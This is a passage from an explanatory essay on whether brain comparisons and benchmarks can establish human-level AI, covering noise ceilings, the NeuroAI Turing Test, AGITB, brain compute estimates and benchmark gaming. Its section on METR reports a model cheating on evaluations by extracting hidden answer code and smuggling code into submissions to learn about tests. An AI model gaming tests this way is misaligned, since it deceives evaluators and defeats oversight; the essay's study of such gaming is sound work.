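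Researchers don't know the true signal and noise, so they have to estimate the ceiling. One method is to split the presentations into two halves and correlate their averages. In the example, each half has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 2, so the halves correlate at 1/3. The standard formula for doubling the amount of data raises this to 0.5, and the square root of 0.5 is 0.71, the correct ceiling. The square root is necessary because 0.5 is the expected correlation between two noisy averages, whereas a model's prediction needn't contain any noise. Maier and colleagues cite work by van Bree and colleagues showing that researchers often skip this step. Skipping it here would give the model a score of 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.90, and make it seem close to the ceiling.

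Another problem is that some methods can count real differences between people's brains as noise. These methods estimate noise from how much recordings of the same image or moment disagree, even if the four recordings come from four people. If the people's true responses vary around their average with a variance of 0.75, the formula that Maier and colleagues derive for one such method gives an estimated ceiling of about 0.61 instead of 0.71, which raises the model's score from 0.64 to 0.73. They find that each of the common methods underestimates the ceiling in some settings, which overstates how closely every model matches the brain.

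### What a high brain score means

Very different networks get nearly the same score on these benchmarks. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) reports that, across a range of architectures, scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 in IT, 0.023 in V4 and 0.021 in V2, an earlier visual area. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks with known properties of V1 built into them did clearly better. Researchers have taken high scores as evidence that a network represents images or sentences in much the way the brain does, but if networks that work differently all predict a brain area about equally well, a good prediction can't show which of them works like the brain.

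The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues objected more broadly in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that these benchmarks rely on correlations across uncontrolled sets of images, in which many features occur together. For example, if most of the ducks in a set of photographs are on water, a network that detects water might predict the activity of neurons that respond to ducks. They would rather test models on psychology experiments that change one feature at a time, and said that deep networks explain almost none of those results.

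Several groups published replies. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, complained that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and said that new comparisons with people could be added to the benchmark. Adding them would answer much of Bowers and colleagues' objection if the controlled experiments carried enough weight in the total score. If they were a few entries among dozens, a network could fail all of them and still rank near the top.

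In 2024, Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers argued that networks predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) largely because they process the backgrounds of images. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, replied that IT neurons also carry information about features unrelated to an object's category, so a good model of IT should process backgrounds too. This is a fair reply if the score is only meant to show how well a network models IT, but it doesn't justify concluding from the score that the network recognises objects the way we do.

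The problem of accidental correlations is clearest for language. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models could predict nearly all the explainable variation in some brain recordings of people reading sentences. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the data. They focused on an fMRI experiment in which people read short passages. The earlier analysis had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar readings whatever their content. With the random split, a feature that encoded only how close together the readings were in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

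Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together. Untrained language models had scored surprisingly well in the original study, but they now explained nothing beyond sentence length and position in the passage. For trained models, those two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score. The small remainder depended on context and sentence structure, so the match wasn't entirely spurious.

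AI models still resemble the brain under stricter tests, but these tests limit what the resemblance could establish about human-level AI. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues followed language models through training and found that their match with the brain's language areas tracked their knowledge of grammar more closely than their ability to reason about the world. The match also became less closely related to how well models predicted the next word once they surpassed people at that task. A brain score might therefore help show whether a system has learned grammar, but it would be a poor guide to how far a system that already writes fluently is from human-level reasoning.

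Shah and colleagues point out that similarity scores can depend on which layer of the network researchers examine and how they define similarity, and that the chosen measure may not be psychologically meaningful.

### Using another brain as the pass mark

A noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model of one particular brain would get, and even another person's brain might not reach it. Feather and colleagues therefore propose the NeuroAI Turing Test, in which a model passes if it differs from brains no more than brains differ from one another. It also has to behave like a person or animal if it is meant to model the whole organism.

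Researchers choose a measure of how much two sets of responses differ. They use it to calculate the distance between every pair of brains, and then between the model and each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no reliable difference between the two groups of distances and the distances from the model aren't systematically larger.

A standard benchmark may leave models little room to improve even if their scores are well below 1. Suppose that, after correction for noise, a model predicts Ana's brain activity with a correlation of 0.60, while Ben's brain activity predicts hers with a correlation of 0.65. The model is far from a perfect score of 1, but it predicts Ana's activity almost as well as Ben's does. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the level of agreement between animals on common recordings from macaque IT and mouse visual cortex, but fall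 far short of it on recordings from part of the macaque frontal cortex.

However, the less alike people's brains are, the easier the test becomes. Suppose two people's maps would correlate at 0.49 without noise, roughly the corrected figure for the two women who did 22 tasks, and that all they have in common is one shared pattern. Each person's map then correlates with the shared pattern at √0.49, or 0.70. A model with nothing of anyone's individual pattern would correlate with each person at 0.70*c*, where *c* is its correlation with the shared pattern. It matches the human level when

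0.70*c* = 0.49, so *c* = 0.70

Such a model accounts for *c*², or about half, of the variation in the pattern that people share. If people's maps correlated at 0.90, the model would have to account for 90% of that variation. The required proportion equals the correlation between people, so the test is easier to pass when people's maps differ more.

The calculation is simplified. Researchers often fit a mapping from one brain to another before comparing them, which can make the brains look more alike and so raise the pass mark. But the problem remains for complex thinking, where people may differ in strategy as well as anatomy.

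Feather and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their test is too lenient. They reply that brains often look less alike than they are because the data include too few neurons, images or repetitions. Researchers can check this by collecting more data and seeing whether agreement between brains rises. In mouse visual cortex, extrapolations suggested that agreement would approach 1 as the number of recorded neurons increased. If agreement levels off below 1, the remaining differences are real, and Feather and colleagues recommend measures that identify what individuals share. For models meant to explain individual differences, they also suggest a stricter test, in which several versions of the model must differ from one another as much as animals do.

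This is a good answer for vision, where more data apparently makes brains look more alike, but it is less reassuring for tasks like mental arithmetic. If Ana and Ben use different methods, more scanning will measure the difference more precisely without removing it. Measuring only what they have in common would raise the pass mark but leave out whatever is specific to Ana's method or Ben's.

Small samples are also a problem, because a model passes the statistical part of the test when researchers fail to find a difference. With three people, there are only three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. The smallest possible p-value under a standard two-sided rank test is then 0.1, so researchers could never find a difference at the usual 0.05 level, however much the model differed from the brains. A very different model would still fail the second condition, but researchers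 would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

A model could also resemble people more than they resemble each other. In the example, a model that captured the shared pattern perfectly would correlate with each person at 0.70, while any two people would correlate at 0.49. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds and expect it especially in higher-level thinking. Under a strict reading of their definition, such a model would fail, because its distances from people would differ systematically from the distances between people.

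Superhuman systems would also fail the test. Feather and colleagues note that researchers don't generally consider superhuman performance brain-like, since it makes a machine easy to distinguish from a person. A system that answered every multiplication problem instantly would fail the behavioural part for that reason alone. Their test therefore assesses whether a system is like a human, not whether it can do what humans do. They allow that artificial systems may surpass the brain, but describe the brain as the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts.

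### Testing for properties of the cortex

The Artificial General Intelligence Testbed, or AGITB, uses no brain recordings at all. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes twelve properties that any system with human-level general intelligence must have, many of them inspired by how the cortex processes signals. The system receives a stream of inputs, each consisting of ten bits with no assigned meaning, and has to predict the next one. These are some of the requirements:

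| Requirement | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Uninformed start | Begin with no knowledge of its environment |
| Determinism | Always change in the same way after the same inputs |
| Trace | Keep a permanent trace of every input |
| Refractory period | Learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is on twice in a row |
| Saturation | Eventually become unable to learn some longer sequences |
| Denoising | Recognise a familiar sequence when one bit is wrong |
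| Generalisation | Apply a learned rule to an input it has never seen |
| Real-time liveness | Take no longer to respond as its experience grows |

In the generalisation test, the system receives patterns that move one position to the right at each step. It then receives a new pattern, 0001001000, and should predict 0000100100. Tests that involve random inputs run 5,000 times, and a single failure on any test fails the system.

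The last three rows of the table describe abilities that we'd expect an intelligent system to have in some form. The case for several others is much weaker. Requiring determinism would exclude a chess program that tossed a coin between two equally good moves, although the coin wouldn't make it less intelligent. The refractory period requirement is based on the fact that a neuron can't fire again immediately after firing. People can still learn a rhythm in which the same drum sounds on two successive beats, but a system that could learn such a sequence would fail the requirement.

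Šprogar concedes that no system with a fixed amount of memory could strictly satisfy the trace requirement, so the test checks for it only over a limited period. He also accepts that adult humans fail the requirement of an uninformed start, which humans plausibly meet only when the cortex begins to develop. Large language models fail this requirement because they have been trained, but identical copies of one would pass the corresponding test because it can only check whether fresh copies of a system are the same. If a system with an adult's knowledge could be generally intelligent as soon as it was switched on, starting without knowledge is one way to reach general intelligence but not a requirement for it.

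Šprogar is also mistaken about what would refute the hypothesis. He writes that an unintelligent system meeting all twelve requirements would refute it. But the hypothesis is that the requirements are necessary, and unintelligent things can meet necessary conditions. Having a heart is necessary for being human, for example, and a dog with a heart doesn't refute this. A generally intelligent system that failed one of the requirements would refute the hypothesis. People who think a generally intelligent system already exists would therefore see its failure on AGITB as evidence against AGITB.

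Passing isn't informative on its own either. Šprogar built a learner out of a small neural network, some statistics about which bits follow which, and a bias toward treating changes as shifts of the whole input. After he tuned it using its earlier failures, it passed all twelve tests, but he says it isn't intelligent in any meaningful sense. He concludes that a pass is informative only if the system's designers didn't know the tests, and reports that no such system has passed.

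### Matching the brain's computing power

An older approach is to estimate how much computation the brain performs and treat a computer of equal power as a milestone toward human-level AI. Computer scientists usually state these estimates in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), reviews the estimates. One method builds an estimate from the brain's parts. Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), that each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and that imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

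Another method scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can imitate. Moravec estimated in the 1990s that a computer could match the retina's detection of edges and motion with about a billion instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the retina.

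The brain's energy use puts an upper limit on how much it can compute. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can perform each second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%.

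Counting operations leaves out the work of moving information around, which often limits large computers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a different unit in *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015). TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, and measures how fast a computer can follow the connections in a very large network. If each signal crossing a synapse counts as following one connection, the calculation is

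(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × (0.1 to 2) signals per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10¹⁴ TEPS

One of the fastest supercomputers of the time, IBM's Sequoia, reached about 0.23 × 10¹⁴, which is already above the lower estimate.

Nobody thought Sequoia was close to human-level intelligence, because matching a brain's capacity doesn't give a machine the brain's abilities. An Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, about as many as Carlsmith thought would probably suffice. But without suitable software, the chip can't do anything a person can do. Carlsmith also says this, and adds that the right software may be very hard to create.

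Brain-level capacity may not be necessary. A pocket calculator can work out 17 × 24 with a tiny fraction of the computation in Ana's brain, and a system with better methods than ours might need less computation for other kinds of thinking too. The estimates are more useful for rough forecasts of when hardware will stop being the main obstacle, but they are imprecise even for that. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a factor of 10,000, which would take about 27 years to cross if affordable computing power doubled every two years.

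### What behaviour may hide

Brain data could be more useful for building AI systems than for grading them. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI systems have uneven abilities because they learn mainly from the products of human thinking, such as text and images, which contain few traces of the thinking itself. If Ana writes "17 × 24 = 408", a reader can't tell that she checked the answer against 20 × 20, or that she nearly gave up. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that affect behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their examples are metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

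To find out whether AI companies test for these functions, Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch reports for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They used an existing classification that sorts mental functions into those AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language, those where AI has made partial progress, such as planning, and those AI researchers have rarely explored, such as empathy. GPT-5.2 assigned each benchmark to the most advanced group it tested. Nearly all were in the middle group. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, in which a system works out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which it helps users with customer-support problems.

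The result follows partly from the classification, since few benchmarks would be expected for functions that researchers have "rarely explored". The models are also from late 2025, and newer releases may come with different tests. More importantly, the two exceptions measure only a system's behaviour. This suggests that better behavioural tests could reveal some of these functions, even if models don't learn them well from ordinary text.

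The case for brain data is therefore stronger for training AI systems. Mineault and colleagues looked at 21 large brain-imaging datasets, each with many hours of scans per person, and found that most cover vision and language, which AI systems already handle well. Neuroscientists do study cognitive flexibility and social reasoning, but usually in short experiments designed to test one hypothesis. According to Mineault and colleagues, nobody has built a large dataset on these functions that could help train an AI system.

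They want to collect three kinds of data:

- **Estimates of hidden mental states.** Researchers would fit models of cognition to large behavioural experiments and use the models to infer what people were thinking.
- **Traces of the process.** These include eye movements, mouse movements and recordings of people thinking aloud.
- **Brain activity recorded together with behaviour.** This would measure directly some of what the other methods have to infer.

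Their first target is about 500 hours of well-labelled data. They choose this figure because other scientists have widely reused datasets of roughly that size, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much brain data training would require.

Some early evidence suggests that the approach can work. Mineault and colleagues cite studies in which further training on brain activity made audio and video models better at tasks involving meaning and social understanding, and others in which it made models harder to fool with altered images. But none of this shows that brain data would help with metacognition or lifelong learning, where they expect it to matter most. It would also have to help more than spending the same money on extra behavioural data, which is much cheaper to collect. To test this, they suggest recording people playing games such as chess or Diplomacy and training systems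 on the different kinds of data from the same games. If a system trained only on the players' moves did just as well, the brain recordings would have added nothing useful.

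## Whether human-level benchmarks must be gamed without a validated account of cognition

The difficulty of measuring human thinking, together with the incentives of AI companies, suggests an argument against trusting any benchmark for human-level AI:

1. Anyone who calls a system human-level infers a capacity from a score.
2. That inference needs a validated account of the processes behind human success, meaning a theory of those processes that has passed independent tests.
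3. No such account exists.
4. Developers optimise their systems for published scores.
5. Optimisation exploits any gap between the score and the capacity.

Therefore, developers will inevitably game human-level benchmarks.

Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without a matching gain in what its designers want to measure. This can happen by accident, as when the answers get into a system's training data.

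### Who defends which premise

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, but several researchers defend parts of it. Jo and Wilson's *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) defends the first premise, arguing that a score is evidence of capability only if we assume some theory of what being capable at the task means. This claim is weaker than the second premise, because their examples of such theories include item response theory, which gives a test-taker an ability without describing how they reach an answer. Jo and Wilson want researchers to state which theory they are using, but don't claim to know which is correct.

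The third premise seems true for any broad claim about human-level AI, because nobody has a tested theory of human thinking as a whole. Psychologists have partial theories, such as Sternberg's account of how people search a short list in memory, but even that account has a serious rival. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) also notes that scientists have no agreed definition of intelligence, and that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different answers when asked for one in 1986.

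*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) supports the fourth premise by describing how high scores bring AI companies prestige, downloads and public trust. One of its cases is Meta's Llama 4. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, this was gaming. Another case is the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for its creation, kept the arrangement secret until it announced its o3 model, and promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

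Chollet comes closest to the fifth premise. He writes that optimising for one metric often leads to shortcuts in everything the metric doesn't measure, and that winning entries in machine-learning competitions are often too specialised for real use. But "often" is weaker than the premise, which says that optimisation exploits *any* gap.

The argument is also missing a step. The second and third premises are about what we can justify, but the fifth requires an actual gap between score and capacity. A test could track a capacity even if nobody had shown that it did. The argument therefore also needs the premise that, without a validated account, there will be gaps that developers can exploit. Whether this is true depends on what has happened to real benchmarks.

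### What reviews of benchmarks found

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 conference articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the articles (53%) gave any evidence of construct validity, 32% included a comparison with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The reviewers' judgements were fairly rough, as agreement beyond chance between two people assessing the same article averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

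Branford and Kraft conclude from this review that many benchmarks are largely useless. That goes too far, because a benchmark can measure what its designers intended even if they never wrote down a justification. The review is mainly evidence that designers neglect to justify their benchmarks. But Bean and colleagues also give an example of a real gap between score and ability that involves no gaming. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A language model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

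Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such gaps in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly, and that a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less. For ability benchmarks, rankings often agreed about as strongly across different abilities as within one. Benchmarks of the same safety property, by contrast, often agreed only weakly.

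The result for abilities doesn't prove that the benchmarks are invalid. Height and arm length correlate strongly in people, but a tape measure can still measure each. If models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything, as the study of 591 language models suggested, even perfect benchmarks would produce similar rankings. The results for BBQ, a set of questions about social groups meant to measure bias, are more troubling. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore raise its model's BBQ score by improving the model's reasoning, without making the model any less biased or intending to game the benchmark.

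### Coding tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix bugs in real software. Each problem comes from an open-source project, and a system solves it if its changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI had software engineers check the problems and in 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it.

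OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, although that name wasn't in the description and a correct solution could have used another. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The audited problems were unusually hard for models, so the rate of faults among the other 362 is probably lower.

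These faults have the opposite effect to gaming, because they make competent systems fail. If all 82 problems were impossible and the rest were sound, a system could score at most about 84% without gaming the benchmark. The best published score had reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on benchmark problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems make up about 6% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by six points in the previous six months. The rise is therefore weak evidence of better programming, though this doesn't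 show that memory caused it.

SWE-bench Verified is therefore a case of both a faulty test and gaming, although the gaming may have been accidental. The two problems made each other worse, since memory helped most where the tests demanded something that even a skilled programmer could not work out. Fixing the `get_annotation` problem required a better description, and fixing the contamination required problems that weren't already public. A theory of how programmers think would not have fixed either one.

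OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some are so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Human reviewers considered 249 of those tasks broken. Even if models had gone from failing all 249 to passing them all, and deserved none of those passes, this would explain only 34 of the 57 points. OpenAI had also found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

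### Cheating on METR's tasks

The clearest case of gaming comes from METR's (2026) tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were meant to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

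The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

None of the three is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards the wrong skill. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

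According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the test may have had too few long tasks to measure such a capable model even without the cheating.

Here the model itself did the gaming, and it could have done so without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to. METR could tell cheating from legitimate work without a theory of how people write software, because each task had rules and researchers could examine what the model did, though they can't know how much cheating they missed.

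### ARC-AGI, from puzzles to games

Chollet designed the ARC benchmark to prevent the kind of shortcut described in the fifth premise. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so their skill is evidence that they can learn other things, whereas a chess program's skill is better evidence of its programmers' intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, and he argues that with enough data, developers can give a system almost any level of skill without giving it that ability.

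Each of the coloured-grid puzzles has a different rule, which the test-taker infers from a few examples. Official scores come from puzzles that the organisers haven't published. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20%. The best in 2024 scored 53.5%, and reasoning models have since scored almost perfectly on the original version. A harder version followed in 2025.

The organisers at the ARC Prize Foundation suspect that keeping the test puzzles secret wasn't enough to protect the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles would then resemble ones the model had already practised on. The Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".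 Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code numbers for ARC's colours, although nobody had told it the code or that the puzzles came from ARC. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising because the organisers publish practice puzzles, but it doesn't show how much the training inflated the score.

Even if the Foundation is right, it isn't obvious that this was gaming. A system that can solve almost any new puzzle of this type has a real skill. Its high score is misleading only if we read it as a measure of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that the benchmark itself may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

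*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models that solve ARC puzzles understand the rules behind them. For each of 400 puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, recognise valid examples, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Five models solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

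Some of this drop is due to requiring five successes. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The study also has no human comparison for the five tests, so we don't know whether ordinary people would pass all five much more often than the models. To check that the new puzzles were solvable, the researchers showed each one to two or three colleagues and kept it if at least one produced the correct grid. The results support the view that a correct grid is weak evidence of a fully usable rule, but they can't show how much of the original scores came from gaming.

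ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to discover both the goal and the rules, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. At first, AI systems could hardly play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it affects what the model can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With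 that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard result.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar, earlier effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison with them less fair. OpenAI also uses these settings in its ordinary products, which counts against calling them a trick for this benchmark. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a more doubtful case, in which a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per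 puzzle. They describe such harnesses as specific to one domain, so the gain is weaker evidence of what the model could do elsewhere.

The difference between Astra's two scores therefore comes from different test conditions and isn't evidence of gaming. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both from the Standard harness. That is still a huge rise, and almost certainly a real improvement at these games, though the scores alone can't rule out that training on many similar games contributed.

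They also don't establish that Astra is human-level in general. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Even "human-level at these games" is ambiguous. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The hidden games may differ in difficulty, but a typical person would clearly score below 100%.

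### Whether prediction can replace a theory

None of these verdicts relied on a theory of how people think, which casts doubt on the second premise. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain why some inferences from scores don't need one. Suppose a system correctly answers 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen two-digit multiplications. We can infer that it would correctly answer about 95% of all 8,100 such problems, with a margin of error below 1.5 points. This requires only a large enough random sample of problems that the system's developers didn't use in training. If a group of accountants scored 90% on the same problems, the system would be at least human-level relative to those people and that task.

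Freiesleben and Zezulka add that larger conclusions need further assumptions. The sample alone doesn't show that the system can multiply three-digit numbers, let alone do an accountant's job. But prediction could justify these conclusions too. Employers use ability tests because people with higher scores tend to do better at work, even though psychologists haven't agreed on a theory of intelligence.

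This evidence comes from people and may not apply to machines, which is the concern behind Melanie Mitchell's warning about human exams. A language model might pass a law exam and still be unable to remember what a client said yesterday. Beger and colleagues cite a related argument by Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) that a benchmark can show understanding of a concept only if machines misunderstand it in the ways people do.

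Jo and Wilson express part of the difficulty as an equation. Classical test theory treats a person's score on a question as their true score plus random error, and the errors cancel out over many questions. For an AI system, they propose

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

- φ is the observed score on a question.
- θ is the system's true score on it.
- s(x) is the effect of how the question is worded.
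- r(h) is the effect of settings such as how much randomness the system uses.
- g(c) is the effect of context, such as earlier instructions.
- ε is random error.

Adding questions reduces the random error but not necessarily the other effects. If a model solves 90% of sums in textbook wording but only 70% across all the ways people would naturally ask them, it will score about 90% on a benchmark in textbook wording, however long the benchmark is.

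This is a good reason not to assume that a human exam works for machines, but it doesn't show that the second premise is true. Researchers can vary the wording and check whether a score predicts how machines perform on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues did something like this when they predicted which unfamiliar questions a model would answer correctly. They rated the demands of each question without needing a theory of how people meet them.

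A weaker version of the premise is harder to reject. Predictive evidence comes from existing systems, so a relationship that held for last year's models could fail for this year's if they work differently, and researchers would find out only after testing them. With a good theory of why some systems succeed, researchers could foresee the failure. But it would have to be a theory of machines, and a theory of human thinking would help only as far as the machines resemble humans.

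### What happened with thermometers

People learned to measure temperature before they understood it. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes the circular problem early scientists faced. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they would have needed to know the temperature already. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers had marked them there, but they disagreed in between. When mercury read 50 degrees, alcohol read about 44.

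In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress with a test that needed very little theory. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air, so he trusted air more. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, and experiments with James Joule let him correct the air thermometer's small errors. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists used imperfect instruments to develop a theory, then used the theory to improve the instruments.

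If they had insisted on a validated theory of heat first, they would have had no measurements to develop it from. The second premise requires the same of AI benchmarks. A version of Regnault's test is also useful for benchmarks. A system should score nearly the same on two sets of questions built in the same way, and a system that has memorised one set will do worse on the other.

However, nobody was paid to make thermometers read higher. A thermometer that Regnault had checked would behave the same way a year later, whereas AI developers change their systems in response to the test. The comparison undermines the second premise but does not affect the fourth or fifth. It may also encourage too much optimism about what researchers will find, because temperature turned out to be a single quantity and "reasoning" may not be.

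### Whether gaming is inevitable

The idea that a measure gets worse when people optimise for it is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

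- Regressional: choosing the highest score partly selects for luck.
- Extremal: a score that tracks a capacity over its usual range stops tracking it at the extremes. On SWE-bench Verified, an early rise from 30% to 60% could reflect better programming, but a rise beyond 84% would mostly reflect knowledge of what the faulty tests required.
- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that doesn't improve the capacity. People with large vocabularies have usually read a lot, but memorising a list of rare words doesn't make anyone well read.
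- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. A company does this if it submits a special version of its model to a leaderboard.

Only the regressional kind is close to inevitable, and it is usually mild. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. The versions' true abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the winner's score will be about 2.8 above the mean and its true ability about 2.2 above. The score is inflated, but the company has still chosen a model much better than average. Testing the winner again on new questions would remove the inflation.

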